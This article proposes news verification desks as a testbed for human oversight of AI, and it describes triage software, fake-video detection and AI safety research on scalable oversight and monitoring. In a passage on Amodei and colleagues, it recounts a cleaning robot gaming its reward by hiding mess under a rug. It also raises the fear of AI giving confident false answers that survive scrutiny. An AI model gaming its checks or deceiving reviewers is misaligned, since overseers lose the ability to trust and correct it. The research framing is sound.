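# Time-Pressured Verification Desks as a Testbed for Human Oversight of AI

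## What is a verification desk, and why might it teach us about overseeing AI?

A verification desk is a newsroom or investigative team that decides whether claims, images and videos are authentic and correctly described. Broadcasters, newspapers and fact-checking organisations run such desks, and software now filters much of the material before a journalist sees it. AI developers have a similar problem, because their systems write code, run commands and send messages faster than people can check, and some of the work is too hard for a checker to judge unaided. Methods of supervising AI in those conditions are called scalable oversight. One proposal is to study scalable oversight on verification desks, where people already do something like it every day.

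A journalist on such a desk might receive a grainy security-camera video of an explosion, posted by an unfamiliar account, as reports of an air strike come in. A detector, software that estimates whether AI generated or altered a piece of media, gives the clip a high score. The editor of the live page wants to know whether to run it. The journalist can accept the score and drop the clip, or spend twenty minutes comparing a gate in the video with older photographs and satellite images while other outlets publish.

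The scene is invented, but most of it has happened. When Israel struck Evin prison in Tehran in June 2025, a black-and-white video of a blast at the entrance was circulating within minutes, CBS News reported. Several fact-checking teams later concluded that it was not authentic. By then, according to the German broadcaster DW, media outlets had taken it for real because the prison really had been attacked and the gate in the video matched real footage. Even Hany Farid, a specialist in image forensics, hedged with the words "If this video is, in fact, fake".

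Fake videos of real events kept appearing in the autumn of 2026. Attacks on Riyadh's airport destroyed a Saudia airliner on 8 October, and the next day Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) rejected a video that supposedly showed the missile hitting it, because the genuine photographs showed only the aftermath. On 17 November, Lead Stories checked a clip that supposedly showed damage to the Kerch Strait Bridge from a drone attack that day. Two online detectors found generative AI in the clip, and one identified Google's AI as the tool. For a video of a damaged skyscraper in Riyadh three days later, Lead Stories also used a check that needs no detector, noting that the established outlets covering the attack had not distributed the footage.

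### How desks work and how they go wrong

These checks rely on open-source intelligence (OSINT), which is investigation using publicly available material such as posts, maps and satellite images. The BBC started its User-Generated Content Hub in 2005 to sift through what the public sent in. The hub had grown to 20 staff by the time Nieman Reports described a morning there, when the whole newsroom was asking whether one anonymous YouTube clip was real. Storyful, a company in Dublin, developed its own verification practices during the Arab Spring, when traditional newsrooms did not know how far to trust the large amount of video coming from Libya, Egypt and Syria. Malachy Browne, who worked at Storyful and later co-founded the visual investigations team at *The New York Times*, told the Reuters Institute that the first question about an event is "did it happen?", followed by what exactly happened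 and who did it. In the Evin case, the answer to the first question could mislead on its own, because the strike had happened but the video did not show it.

Some desks are now large. The BBC's *Explaining the 'how'*, which announced BBC Verify, describes a team of about 60 journalists with forensic and open-source intelligence (OSINT) skills. On one day in September 2025, BBC Verify geolocated (matched to a place on the map) footage of a storm surge smashing through hotel doors in Hong Kong, authenticated videos from Gaza City and compared clips of a refinery fire in Russia. Plenty of the material that desks receive is genuine. The following month, for example, BBC Verify confirmed footage of an explosion at a Russian munitions factory that killed at least 12 people.

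Even 60 people cannot look at everything, and most organisations have fewer. According to the newsletter News Machines, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact processes about a third of a million sentences each weekday and employs 15 journalists to write its checks, or roughly 22,000 sentences per journalist. Organisations handle this volume through triage, automated sorting that determines which items reach a person and in what order. Triage affects the result before anyone has exercised judgement, because a person may never see an item that the software ranks low.

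A filter makes two kinds of error. A false alarm flags a harmless item, and a miss lets a harmful or false one through. On a verification desk, a miss can put a fabricated explosion on air, but a false alarm can do just as much harm. In January 2020, a Ukrainian airliner came down in Iran, killing all 176 people on board, and Iranian officials called a missile strike "scientifically impossible". The next day, according to Columbia Journalism Review, *The New York Times* published a 20-second video that showed a missile causing the explosion. If a desk had wrongly rejected the clip as fake, it would have discarded strong evidence against the denial.

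Both errors can occur in a single file. Full Fact examined a set of explosion clips, most of them suspected AI fakes, but two experts agreed that the third was probably real. In that clip, the security camera goes dark after the blast, which doesn't happen in the suspected fakes. A single label for the whole set, whether "AI" or "genuine", would probably have been wrong for at least one clip.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. A journalist might drop a genuine clip because a detector scored it as likely fake, or pass a fake because no warning appeared. The second mistake is easier to overlook because nothing visible happens when the journalist makes it.

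Time pressure makes all of this harder, and it comes partly from competition and partly from how quickly the available material gets worse. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Fact-Check Dispatch*, from the European Broadcasting Union's verification network, describes a "golden window" of about 30 minutes after a story breaks, before old and unrelated videos that users pass off as new flood the platforms. A desk that waits has more time to think but must search through more of these videos. The network says the window is shrinking rapidly.

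### Two meanings of scalable oversight

"Scalable oversight" covers two different problems, and the desk bears on them unequally.

In the older formulation, people can judge an AI's work but don't have time to check all of it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, describes a robot that cleans an office. The ideal measure of its work is how happy the user would be after a few hours of inspecting the result in detail. Nobody can do that for every training example, so the designers rely on simpler signals, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot trained on that signal can score well by hiding the mess under the rug. The paper proposes combining a few careful judgements with frequent readings of an imperfect substitute. In one version, the robot sees its true reward on only a small fraction of its attempts and has to learn which simpler signals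 predict that reward on the rest. The paper also discusses having a person approve an agent's risky actions, where the same problem arises because there may be too many actions for human oversight to be practical, or they may come too fast for people to judge.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight by ability instead, as supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. Extra time does not solve this problem, because a reviewer with a free month may still fail to see why an expert-level answer is wrong. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists both difficulties as sources of the oversight problem: frequent human evaluation is expensive, and complex behaviour is hard to evaluate at all.

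Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced a separate term for the problem of ability. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) describe "amplified oversight" as supervising any single situation as closely as possible to how a human would if they completely understood all the reasons for the AI's output. They add that the term need not cover supervising a great many situations, as monitoring requires. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) add the condition that this imagined human has unlimited ability to reflect on the decision. They give the example of an AI-written contract of several thousand pages, which expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify. If a second AI, trained to find flaws, points to a few suspect lines, a person can quickly judge whether those lines defeat the contract's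 purpose.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) explains in a footnote that it uses "amplified oversight" because "scalable oversight" may also refer to oversight across a large number of inputs. However, a short post by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues about the same work treats the two terms as synonyms. DeepMind divides the work itself more clearly. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes amplified oversight as helping weak overseers give good incentives to strong systems during training, and lists the monitoring of deployed agents as a different line of work.

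Most research under either name has addressed the problem of ability. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that volume is the more urgent problem. They expect the quantity of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before the output exceeds what experts can understand. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, so the quantity is hard to dispute. It is less certain that volume will become a problem long before ability does, since a model can exceed its reviewers' understanding on some tasks while also producing more work than they can check on others.

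A verification desk's main problem is volume. Given a day, a trained journalist can usually find out where someone filmed a clip of a street, but forty other clips are waiting. Ability is also starting to become a problem. Synthetic video is reaching the point where journalists can't tell whether it is real by looking closely, so desks use detectors whose workings few journalists could check. Browne expects visual and audio verification to become "extremely challenging".

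### The likeness, point by point

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands or sending messages. The table compares the work of a verification desk with the work of overseeing such agents.

| Feature | On a verification desk | In the oversight of AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming stream | Claims, images and videos from social media, broadcasts and the public | Commands, code changes, messages and other actions |
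| Automated filter | Detectors and triage software that flag and rank items | A cheap monitor that screens every output and escalates suspicious or unclear ones |
| Scarce human attention | A few journalists for thousands of items | A few reviewers, or one user who approves actions |
| Deadline | Minutes, before rivals publish and recycled clips flood in | Seconds or minutes, while the agent waits or carries on |
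| Costly errors on both sides | Publishing a fake, or discarding genuine evidence | Letting a harmful action through, or blocking useful work |
| True answer often emerges later | New footage, satellite images, official admissions | Failed tests, logs, investigations after an incident |

The second row describes something close to triage. Shah and colleagues' 2025 DeepMind paper proposes "hierarchical supervision", in which a cheap system monitors all of a model's outputs and passes the most suspicious or unclear ones to more capable and more expensive monitors. The expensive monitor is a journalist on a verification desk, but it may be another AI in DeepMind's design, because the plan does not rely only on humans for oversight once systems become powerful enough, though people generally keep some role.

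The last row matters most for running experiments. Researchers can judge how good an overseer is only if they eventually learn which decisions were right, and later news often shows this. It is a separate question whether the other rows still apply to agents that act in seconds.

### Why a working desk rather than a laboratory

The testbed is a proposal that combines work from journalism, human-computer interaction and AI safety. No published study appears to have run a live desk as an experiment in scalable oversight, and Bodkin and colleagues are not aware of any literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output. The argument for trying a desk is based on what laboratory studies have had to leave out.

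Verification desks employ skilled people, whom some experiments on AI oversight deliberately exclude. Bowman and colleagues, for example, used a design called sandwiching, in which the AI is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. They hired ten people, five for each of two tasks, and each person answered 100 questions. One task concerned stories of about 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes, so they had to rely on an AI assistant that was often wrong. With its help they beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points, and their own unaided scores by up to 36. In each group, though, one person did far better unaided than the other four (89% against 49% on the stories). The researchers left both out of the results because sandwiching needs participants who lack some skill that the AI has. Because its staff are skilled,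 a verification desk is well suited to studying how long queues and time limits affect competent people, but not to testing whether novices can supervise an expert system.

Oversight researchers have already studied fact-checking. In a talk titled *Scalable Oversight*, Sophie Bridgers of DeepMind said that it is a realistic safety problem, that people already find it hard, and that the truth is arguably more objective than a judgement of preference or quality. Jain and colleagues used 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's Gemini models and found that dividing the work between people and AI did better than either alone. Their raters were online crowd workers, screened for general competence but not for ability to verify facts.

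Journalists also have more at stake than crowd workers. Their mistakes are published under the outlet's name, while a crowd worker's wrong answer is averaged with other people's. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. If that holds in newsrooms, studies of crowd workers may overstate the bias among professional staff. But fatigue could increase that bias. For the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, Ramaa Sharma interviewed 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics and found human review under strain. Scroll, an Indian news site, has limited how much AI-assisted output it expects its staff to review. This evidence concerns copy produced with AI rather than incoming video, but the reviewers tire in much the same way, and a one-hour session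 with paid volunteers would probably not reveal that fatigue.

Finally, some of the material a desk checks comes from people who want it to pass as real. Researchers at Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub told CBS News that a coordinated network of accounts was amplifying some of the fabricated Iran footage in June 2025 to undermine confidence in the Iranian government. Oversight researchers need tests that include this kind of opponent, which ordinary test questions lack, because one failure they fear is an AI that produces confident, false answers that survive human scrutiny.

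Laboratory experiments still have one large advantage over verification desks, because the experimenter has the answers before the first participant sits down, while a desk has to wait for them. The photographs of the actual damage at Evin date from two days after the strike. *The New York Times* revised its account of the airliner some days after its first report, when new video led it to conclude that two missiles had been fired.

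## How does an item get from first alert to a decision to publish?

A verification desk often makes two decisions about the same item. On a live story, it has minutes to decide whether to use, hold or reject the material. Days later, it may publish a fact-check that sets out the evidence for readers. Both decisions rely on the same kinds of checks, but the desk usually has to make the first one before it has finished them.

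### Two clocks

On the evening of 13 November 2026, people on social media reported drones over American air bases in eastern England. Howard Altman of the defence site TWZ asked the US Air Force about the reports. His article that evening, *Suspected Drones Over RAF Lakenheath Just Triggered Security Response* (2026), included an official's confirmation of "suspected unauthorized drone activity" at the base. It described a video from an open-source account only as "purporting to show" the sound of sirens near another base. *US air force responds to suspected drone activity over UK airbase* (2026), from the Singapore broadcaster CNA, went online at 21:35 British time.

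Another video, of red lights moving fast across the sky, also circulated as footage of the incident. On 18 November, Full Fact's *Video of red lights in the sky predates suspected drone incident* (2026) rated the claim false because the clip had been online since at least 31 May, months before the incident. The verdict came five days after the incident, but the check itself took less time than that, since the five days include however long the clip took to spread, reach the fact-checkers and be selected for checking.

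Fact-checks of the fakes that followed the Riyadh airport attack show a similar gap. Lead Stories took a day, while Full Fact's *Old and fake videos shared as Riyadh airport attacks* (2026) appeared on 14 October, six days after the attack. It covered AI-generated footage and an old video of Dubai airport. The next day, Full Fact's *AI video of plane at Riyadh airport exploding circulates online* (2026) separately rated a clip of a missile hitting a plane "False". After the November attack on the city's PIF Tower, Lead Stories' *FAKE PIF Tower Video Does NOT Show Real Damage From Houthi Attack* (2026) appeared in two days and Full Fact's *Fake video of attack on Saudi Arabian tower shared online* (2026) in seven.

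None of these verdicts could have helped an editor running a live page during the attacks, but researchers could later use them to assess that editor's decisions.

### The steps

The table lists the steps in their usual order. Newsrooms seldom publish timings for individual steps, so the times are rough estimates for one short clip.

| Step | What software does | What people do | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
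| Spotting | Sends alerts, searches trends, follows lists of accounts | Read tips and watch familiar sources | Continuous |
| Selection | Groups and ranks claims | Weigh reach against likely harm | Minutes live; a daily meeting for fact-checks |
| Earlier copies | Splits video into still frames and looks for matches | Decide whether a match is the same footage | Minutes, if a copy is searchable |
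| Source and uploader | Looks up accounts and websites | Find the first poster and consider their motives | Minutes to hours |
| Geolocation | Supplies maps, satellite images and suggested places | Match buildings, signs and terrain | Minutes for a landmark, otherwise hours |
| Dating | Calculates the sun's position, retrieves weather records | Compare shadows, weather and known events | Minutes to hours |
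| AI manipulation | Reads watermarks and file data, runs detectors | Look for inconsistencies, consult specialists | Seconds for a score; hours or days for an expert |
| Contact | Helps find contact details | Call uploaders, witnesses and officials | Minutes, or no reply at all |
| Second reader | Provides shared documents and task boards | Repeat or question the checks | Minutes live; hours for a fact-check |
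| Editor's decision | Nothing essential | Use, hold or reject | Minutes; longer with legal review |

Finding items to check still takes a lot of manual work. In *Autonomation, not Automation* (Hrckova, Moro and colleagues, 2022), a Central European fact-checker describes going through notorious sources every morning, using lists that can contain 800 social media pages. Tips from the public cover some of what these searches miss, especially in private messaging groups, which fact-checkers have no automated way to monitor.

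Popularity is only one factor in selecting a claim to check. Procter, Arana-Catania and colleagues (2023), in *Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support*, interviewed eight people at Full Fact and a mainstream British news organisation. One news editor considered how far a claim had spread, how severe its consequences could be, and whether a fact-check would give an obscure falsehood a larger audience. A claim rejected on these grounds can be reconsidered later. For example, one article on ivermectin was in preparation for months, until people started rushing to buy the drug.

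Searching for earlier copies is often the quickest way to reject a clip, as the Lakenheath video shows, but sound and pictures need separate searches. Full Fact's *Video of Flydubai plane isn't from Israel flight attack incident* (2026) covers a clip supposedly from a flight on which someone had reportedly stabbed a pilot. The pictures showed a different flight over Dubai, and the sound came from a 2022 video of turbulence.

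Staff also search for earlier fact-checks. In March 2026, several Taiwanese outlets ran an image of Nicolás Maduro, the ousted Venezuelan leader, in a prison cell. Colombia Check had already shown in January that the image was AI-generated, according to the Hong Kong fact-checking project Annie Lab (2026). A search in the right language would probably have prevented the mistake.

GoTranscript's *BBC Explains How It Verifies Viral News Videos (Full Transcript)* describes locating a clip by comparing street signs, terrain and building shapes with satellite images, and by listening for local dialects. Shadows and weather records help establish when it was filmed. The outside material this work depends on is getting scarcer. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *When seeing is no longer believing*, reports that the satellite company Planet Labs stopped releasing daily images of the Middle East in April 2026.

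Checks for AI manipulation combine several kinds of evidence. In *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated*, published after the US captured Maduro in January 2026, EBU Spotlight used a tool that reads the watermarks in images from Google's AI, then cross-referenced visual details. Hany Farid told Full Fact that heavy editing can damage or remove a watermark, so a missing one proves little. For one Maduro image, Full Fact also had an account holder's statement that they had made the picture with AI, a second expert's list of odd reflections and textures, and real footage in which Maduro's clothes and escorts looked different. Abu-Fadel quotes the verification expert Henk van Ess, who warns that fakes are harder to detect when only one detail of an authentic photograph has been altered, such as the badge on a soldier's uniform.

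Journalists can contact the source to answer questions that the file leaves open. The golden rule at the BBC's User-Generated Content Hub was to get whoever had posted the material on the phone, according to Nieman Lab's *A look inside the BBC's verification hub* (2012).

### Second readers and editors

Fact-checkers rarely work alone. At Full Fact, at least three people must look at each piece, and a complicated one can involve eight or ten. A fact-checker there told Procter and colleagues that reviewers do virtually as much work as writers because they rebuild the evidence from the beginning. The mainstream news organisation usually relied on outside experts instead, partly to protect its reputation for impartiality, so editors reviewing a draft first asked who the writer had spoken to.

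Juneja and Mitra (2022) interviewed 26 people from 16 organisations on four continents for *Human and technological infrastructures of fact-checking* and found similar layers of review. News desk editors approve or reject the claims that fact-checkers pitch, then help them find data and experts. The draft goes through two or three rounds of copy-editing, each with a different editor. The first editor checks whether the central argument holds, and if it doesn't, the piece goes back to the news desk. Hrckova and colleagues found that all the Central European organisations they studied consulted at least one editor before publishing a fact-check.

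If the reviewer repeats the writer's work, a second check nearly doubles the labour, and it produces an independent judgement, which a quick glance at the writer's conclusion would not. A live desk can't do this for every clip, but on a big story it can put several people on the same footage at once.

### A Saturday in Minneapolis

Border Patrol agents shot and killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive-care nurse, in Minneapolis on Saturday 24 January 2026. The encounter began at around 9 a.m., according to CBS News' *Visual investigation, witness accounts of deadly Minneapolis shooting at odds with official statements*. Good Morning America later used six verified videos to build a timeline, timed to the second, that shows agents firing ten shots in less than five seconds.

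*How We Determined That Minneapolis Videos Contradicted Federal Officials* (Scheffler, 2026) describes how *The New York Times* responded to the shooting. By midday, its visual investigations team had footage from a few angles. The team published its first analysis that day and several more by Monday. It used six bystander videos of the shooting and about a dozen others of what happened before and after. Several people assessed the same material and cross-checked one another to guard against confirmation bias.

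*The Wall Street Journal* divided the work by task. In Storybench's *How an open-source investigation by the Wall Street Journal unmasked the official narrative*, Brenna T. Smith recalls waking to a call from her editor. She searched social media for footage, then used reverse image search and geolocation to authenticate it. The clips were easy to find, but it was difficult to work out who had posted each one first, because every newsroom was looking for the same people, many of whom had just watched a man die. A colleague used police-scanner recordings to narrow down the timing and followed what officials were saying. Another synchronised the clips so the team could watch one moment from several angles. The *Star Tribune* in Minneapolis synchronised clips by lining up the gunshot spikes in each soundtrack, according to Poynter (2026).

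A couple of hours after Smith started, a video arrived from Stella Carson, the bystander who had been filming from closest range. Until then, the team had mostly seen officers' backs from across the street. A desk that settled its account in the first hour would have missed the best evidence. Smith's team also tried to assemble its story quickly because the newspaper's lawyers and standards editors still had to review it before publication.

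People who knew Pretti helped verify later material. Snopes' *Real videos show confrontation between Alex Pretti and federal officers* reports that when videos surfaced of a confrontation that had taken place 11 days before the shooting, his family and their lawyer confirmed the videos were authentic.

This case was favourable in some ways. It happened in daylight, many people filmed it, and large newsrooms could call in extra staff. Much of the footage was real, although AI-retouched images also circulated, according to EBU Spotlight's *Video verification at the heart of the U.S. 'inflection point'*. Other events leave less footage to check. Abu-Fadel reports that Alison Killing of the *Financial Times* says open-source footage from Iran and Gaza has dropped dramatically compared with Syria and Ukraine. For a strike that two people filmed at night, a first analysis would probably take longer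 than a few hours.

### What staff want software to do

Fact-checkers mostly want help with finding things, and much less with reaching a verdict. Hrckova and colleagues interviewed nine of them at five Slovak, Czech and Polish organisations, then surveyed 24 people from 21 organisations across Europe. The survey covered 13 problems. Respondents rated how often each one came up, from 1 (never) to 6 (several times a day), and how difficult it was, from 1 to 5. The researchers then calculated

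importance = median frequency × median difficulty,

which gives a maximum of 30. Monitoring and the search for evidence came out as the biggest burdens, along with finding other versions of a false post. One fact-checker said that the last of these took about half of the team's time. Reaching the verdict was not a problem, and respondents enjoyed it. The formula is crude, since a difficult task that rarely comes up (2 × 5) scores the same as an easy one that comes up often (5 × 2), but the interviews support the overall pattern.

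The people who spoke to Procter and colleagues wanted early warnings about claims going viral, quick summaries of the evidence and help finding credible experts. They thought a machine could settle only a small fraction of claims by itself, such as a statement about the current inflation rate. Those who spoke to Juneja and Mitra were also sceptical of full automation, and wanted systems that explain their results and keep people involved in decisions. An editor at *The Washington Post* said that one alert service had helped the team find something to check perhaps ten times in several years.

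These interviews and surveys took place between late 2020 and spring 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so staff may now be willing to hand more of the work to software. They also mostly cover people who write fact-checks. Someone on a live desk, with minutes to decide, may want a verdict from software more than a fact-checker with two days does.

Current tools still mainly find and display evidence. One example is the Verification Plugin, a Chrome extension with more than 140,000 users. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes one of its main components, the Verification Assistant. A journalist pastes in a link or uploads a file, and the software extracts the text, images, videos and links and sends them to several services at the same time. One service compares the first 100 characters of the text with a database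 of known fakes, and another searches that database for similar images. A third checks whether the website or social media account appears on lists of unreliable sources or in earlier debunks.

The assistant then recommends tools for each image or video. For images, these include a magnifier, a metadata reader, forensic analysis, a location estimator and a detector for synthetic pictures. Another tool reads C2PA data, a standard record of a file's origin and edits. For video, the plugin can run a deepfake detector and extract keyframes, the still images that journalists use for reverse searches. The journalist has to interpret the combined results.

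Milner and colleagues surveyed 72 people at an international fact-checking conference. About 61% used the tool often or very often, and overall satisfaction averaged 3.56 out of 5. The survey recorded opinions and did not measure how much time the tool saved or whether it led to better decisions. Some components are much weaker than others. The classifier that looks for persuasion techniques in text had an average F1 score of 23.7 out of 100, with every technique weighted equally. F1 penalises both misses and false alarms. A journalist who sees all the results on one screen could easily weigh them too equally.

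### Hold, publish with a doubt, or correct later

A desk that runs out of time can hold an item and wait for better evidence instead of calling it true or false, as *The New York Times* did with some images of Maduro. Donald Trump announced the capture at 4:21 a.m. on 3 January, according to CJR's *When to Publish News of War* (2026), and unverified pictures of Maduro soon circulated. The newspaper's specialists found inconsistencies in the images, including an unusual second row of windows in an aircraft cabin, and it decided not to publish them, according to SEE Check's *AI Images of Nicolás Maduro's Arrest Circulate on Numerous Media Outlets*. It did publish a photograph from a known source, a post by Trump showing Maduro on a US warship, and explained that choice the next day, according to CounterPunch's *On Seeing the Photo of Nicolás Maduro Aboard the U.S.S. Iwo Jima* (2026).

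Fact-checkers can also leave an item without a final verdict. Malashenko (2026), in *This 'Official Photo' Of Maduro In U.S. Custody Can NOT Be Traced*, found no evidence that one image came from the government and noted that the windows in it didn't match those of any vessel or aircraft that had carried Maduro. The picture was labeled "Unverified".

Publishing with a stated doubt is faster than holding the story, and it works best when the desk can say exactly which part is uncertain. In June 2025, a BBC Verify journalist reported on a deadly incident near Rafah of which the Israeli army, the Hamas-run health authority and the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation gave conflicting accounts. The journalist stated where the security-camera footage was filmed but did not choose between the accounts. FactCheck.org's *Video Analyses at Odds with DHS Statements on Minneapolis Shooting* (2026) similarly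 set out contradictions in the official version while warning that the investigation was at an early stage.

A general disclaimer offers less protection. The BBC once used one with a photograph that supposedly showed a massacre in Syria but was taken in Iraq in 2003. The BBC removed the photograph after 90 minutes. By then other publications were reporting the error, and few readers or commentators accepted the disclaimer, according to Nieman Reports.

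Correction is the last option, and even careful teams sometimes need it when new evidence appears. After the explosion at the Al-Ahli hospital complex in Gaza City on 17 October 2023, news organisations examined the same bystander footage and reached conflicting conclusions. The Associated Press amended its investigation when new videos appeared but stood by its broader assessment. CNN added an editor's note, and *The New York Times* later acknowledged problems with its early coverage, Abu-Fadel reports. A correction can't reach everyone who saw the first version, but if the desk keeps both versions, it has a dated record of what it believed.

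Public records of this kind are patchy. The BBC launched a Verify Live blog in June 2025 as part of a push for transparency, but in May 2026 BBC Verify's executive editor told staff that the blog would not return from a pause, according to The Spectator's *BBC Verify's greatest hits* (2026), which cites *The Times*. Researchers who want to compare live decisions with later verdicts will probably need a newsroom's internal logs.

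## How does software decide what people get to see?

Triage software may score sentences on whether they merit checking, match new claims to old fact-checks, look for bursts of similar posts, or rank items by reach or likely harm. One system can do several of these in turn.

### Scoring sentences

Full Fact's tools split news articles, live television, podcasts and social media pages into single sentences. A classifier then labels the type of claim in each sentence, such as a claim about a quantity, cause and effect, or the future. Full Fact built the classifier by training BERT, a Google language model, on its own labelled examples. The software then removes some types of claim, such as predictions, which fact-checkers can't verify. This reduces hundreds of thousands of sentences to tens of thousands, still far more than 15 writers can read.

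Other models sort and rank the remaining claims. Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025) describes one that sorts articles into 17 broad topics and another that gives each claim a "checkworthiness" score, an estimate of how likely the claim is to be worth a fact-checker's time. Each morning, staff see the highest-scoring claims under each topic. One of these claims came from a misreported study of prostate cancer screening. A fact-checker contacted the study's author, who corrected the report and alerted a newspaper, which then corrected its own story. Full Fact has also used generative AI to find health claims in long videos, including a two-hour podcast that contained serious misinformation about vaccines. Staff do not use the tool to judge whether the claims are true.

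These accounts describe successes but do not estimate how many important claims the tools miss. Public competitions measure performance, but on fixed test sets instead of a live stream. In the 2024 round of CheckThat!, an annual competition in automated fact-checking, teams built systems to label tweets and debate sentences as worth checking or not. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 1 on Check-Worthiness Estimation* (Hasanain, Suwaileh and colleagues, 2024) reports best F1 scores of 0.80 in English, 0.73 in Dutch and 0.57 in Arabic, where 1 would be perfect. The Arabic test posts concerned the war in Gaza, while the training data came from earlier rounds of the competition. That mismatch may explain part of the gap, and a desk faces it too whenever a new story breaks. Results still vary by language on *MultiCW* (2026), a newer multilingual benchmark.

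A single score also hides disagreement about what is worth checking. *Exploring Multidimensional Checkworthiness* (2024) describes this judgement as subjective and even personal, so a ranking that suits a health specialist may be of little use to a political reporter.

### Matching new claims to old fact-checks

False claims often come back in different words, and a desk saves a lot of work if software can recognise one that somebody has already checked. Full Fact began by converting sentences into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The more nearly parallel two vectors are, the closer in meaning the sentences should be, but the method often confused different people or places. It could match a claim about unemployment in Leeds with one about Leicester, for example. Full Fact therefore added software that recognises names and parts of speech, and trained a neural network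 to estimate how likely two claims were to match.

More recently, Full Fact has added a generative model, which needs far fewer examples and is easier to adapt to new languages. According to a newsletter from the International Fact-Checking Network, the newer models catch paraphrases that the old systems would miss, and they also estimate a claim's potential harm.

Peng, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *SemEval-2025 Task 7*, report on a competition in this kind of matching. For each social media post, a system had to pick ten candidates from a pool of claims that fact-checkers had already examined. The pool for matching across languages held about 272,000 claims. The score was

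success@10 = posts with a correct match among the ten candidates ÷ all posts.

*Duluth at SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025) describes a system that compared weighted word counts and scored 0.69 when the post and the claim were in the same language. *fact check AI at SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025) describes a system built from small language models that scored 0.92 on the same task, ranking tenth, and 0.80 when the languages differed, ranking fifth.

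A desk would probably get worse results. Every post in the test had a known match, so the competition did not measure how often a system offers a plausible but wrong fact-check for a new claim. A person still has to read the ten candidates. In the dataset that the competition grew out of, about 15% of the links between posts and fact-checks depended on something visible in an image or video, which a text-only system cannot use.

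Squash, an app from Duke University's Reporters' Lab, transcribed live speeches and debates and displayed a fact-check whenever a politician repeated a claim that someone had already checked. Nieman Lab's *A lesson in automated journalism* (2020), by Reporters' Lab co-directors Bill Adair and Mark Stencel, describes some of the matches as comically bad. If Donald Trump made a claim about space travel, for example, Squash might display a fact-check about the bureaucracy of building a road. Because of these wrong matches, the team put people back in charge by building Gardener, a tool that lets a person choose among the matches Squash suggests.

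The lab also learned that journalists can ignore good suggestions. It sent them a daily email of claims that a program called ClaimBuster had found in tweets and cable news transcripts. The email looked the same every day and included many statements by television reporters, which fact-checkers had little interest in. One of these emails included a tweet by Kanye West about a Wisconsin company, but the *Milwaukee Journal Sentinel* published a fact-check only after the lab sent a personal message. The lab eventually hired a student to pick the best one or two claims and write a livelier email called "Best of the Bot".

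Language models have improved a lot since 2020, so matches as bad as the one about road building should now be much rarer. But a better model would not make people more likely to open a dull email.

### Detecting events from bursts of posts

When news breaks, there may be no earlier fact-check to match, but several people may start posting about the same thing at once. Reuters Tracer, which the news agency Reuters was using by 2017, looked for such bursts in more than 12 million tweets a day, about 2% of all Twitter traffic. Liu, Nourbakhsh and colleagues explain how the system worked in *Reuters Tracer* (2017).

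The software first removed spam, advertising and chit-chat. Its designers preferred to let some noise through rather than lose real events, and the filter removed 78% of tweets while wrongly discarding less than 1% of the useful ones. The software then grouped the remaining tweets by content. Three similar tweets made a cluster, and if that cluster did not fit into an existing one, Tracer treated it as a new event. It scored each event's newsworthiness from its topic, the people and places in it, and the attention it was getting. The score for attention was

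attention = log(number of tweets) ÷ log(500), up to a maximum of 1.

A cluster of 3 tweets scores 0.18 and a cluster of 50 scores 0.63. Because the scale is logarithmic, growth from 5 tweets to 50 raises the score as much as growth from 50 to 500, which helps an event get noticed before it goes viral.

In one week of August 2017, Tracer processed an average of about 513,000 tweets an hour. About 107,000 of them passed the noise filter. Tracer grouped 26,000 into 678 clusters and rated 279 of those clusters as potentially newsworthy. Reuters' staff of more than 2,500 journalists produced about 140 internal alerts and 11 stories an hour.

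Tracer was fast but less reliable at judging importance. After an explosion at a SpaceX rocket site in Florida in September 2016, its headline appeared eight minutes before Reuters' first alert, though it began "Awaiting verification". Two annotators graded 400 clusters, and 67% of the ones Tracer had picked as major news deserved the label. Tracer found 59% of the major news in the sample. For events that no news agency had yet reported, the figures fell to 58% and 52%, so Tracer was less accurate when an early alert would have been most valuable.

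### Ranking by reach or by harm

Software can easily count views and shares, but these are a poor guide to what needs checking. Breaking news, for example, is often both popular and accurate (Nakov, Corney and colleagues, 2021, *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers*).

Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, examined 112 Full Fact articles about content that AI had, or may have, generated or altered. They judged that 46 items had substantive potential to cause or contribute to specific harms, and that the other 66 had little or none. Even among items with at least a million views, a clear majority had little or no potential for harm. A claim can also do great damage when few people hear it. In 2000, very few South Africans had heard the false theory that HIV does not cause AIDS, but President Thabo Mbeki had, and he changed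 the country's health policy with disastrous results.

*Fact checking what matters* (Cunliffe-Jones, 2026) uses three questions to explain the model behind the judgements about the 112 items. Would believing the claim give people a substantially false understanding? Do enough people believe it to cause a particular harm? Are those people able and motivated to act on it? In Hong Kong, for example, many people believed false claims about the health benefits of unpasteurised milk but could not buy it there.

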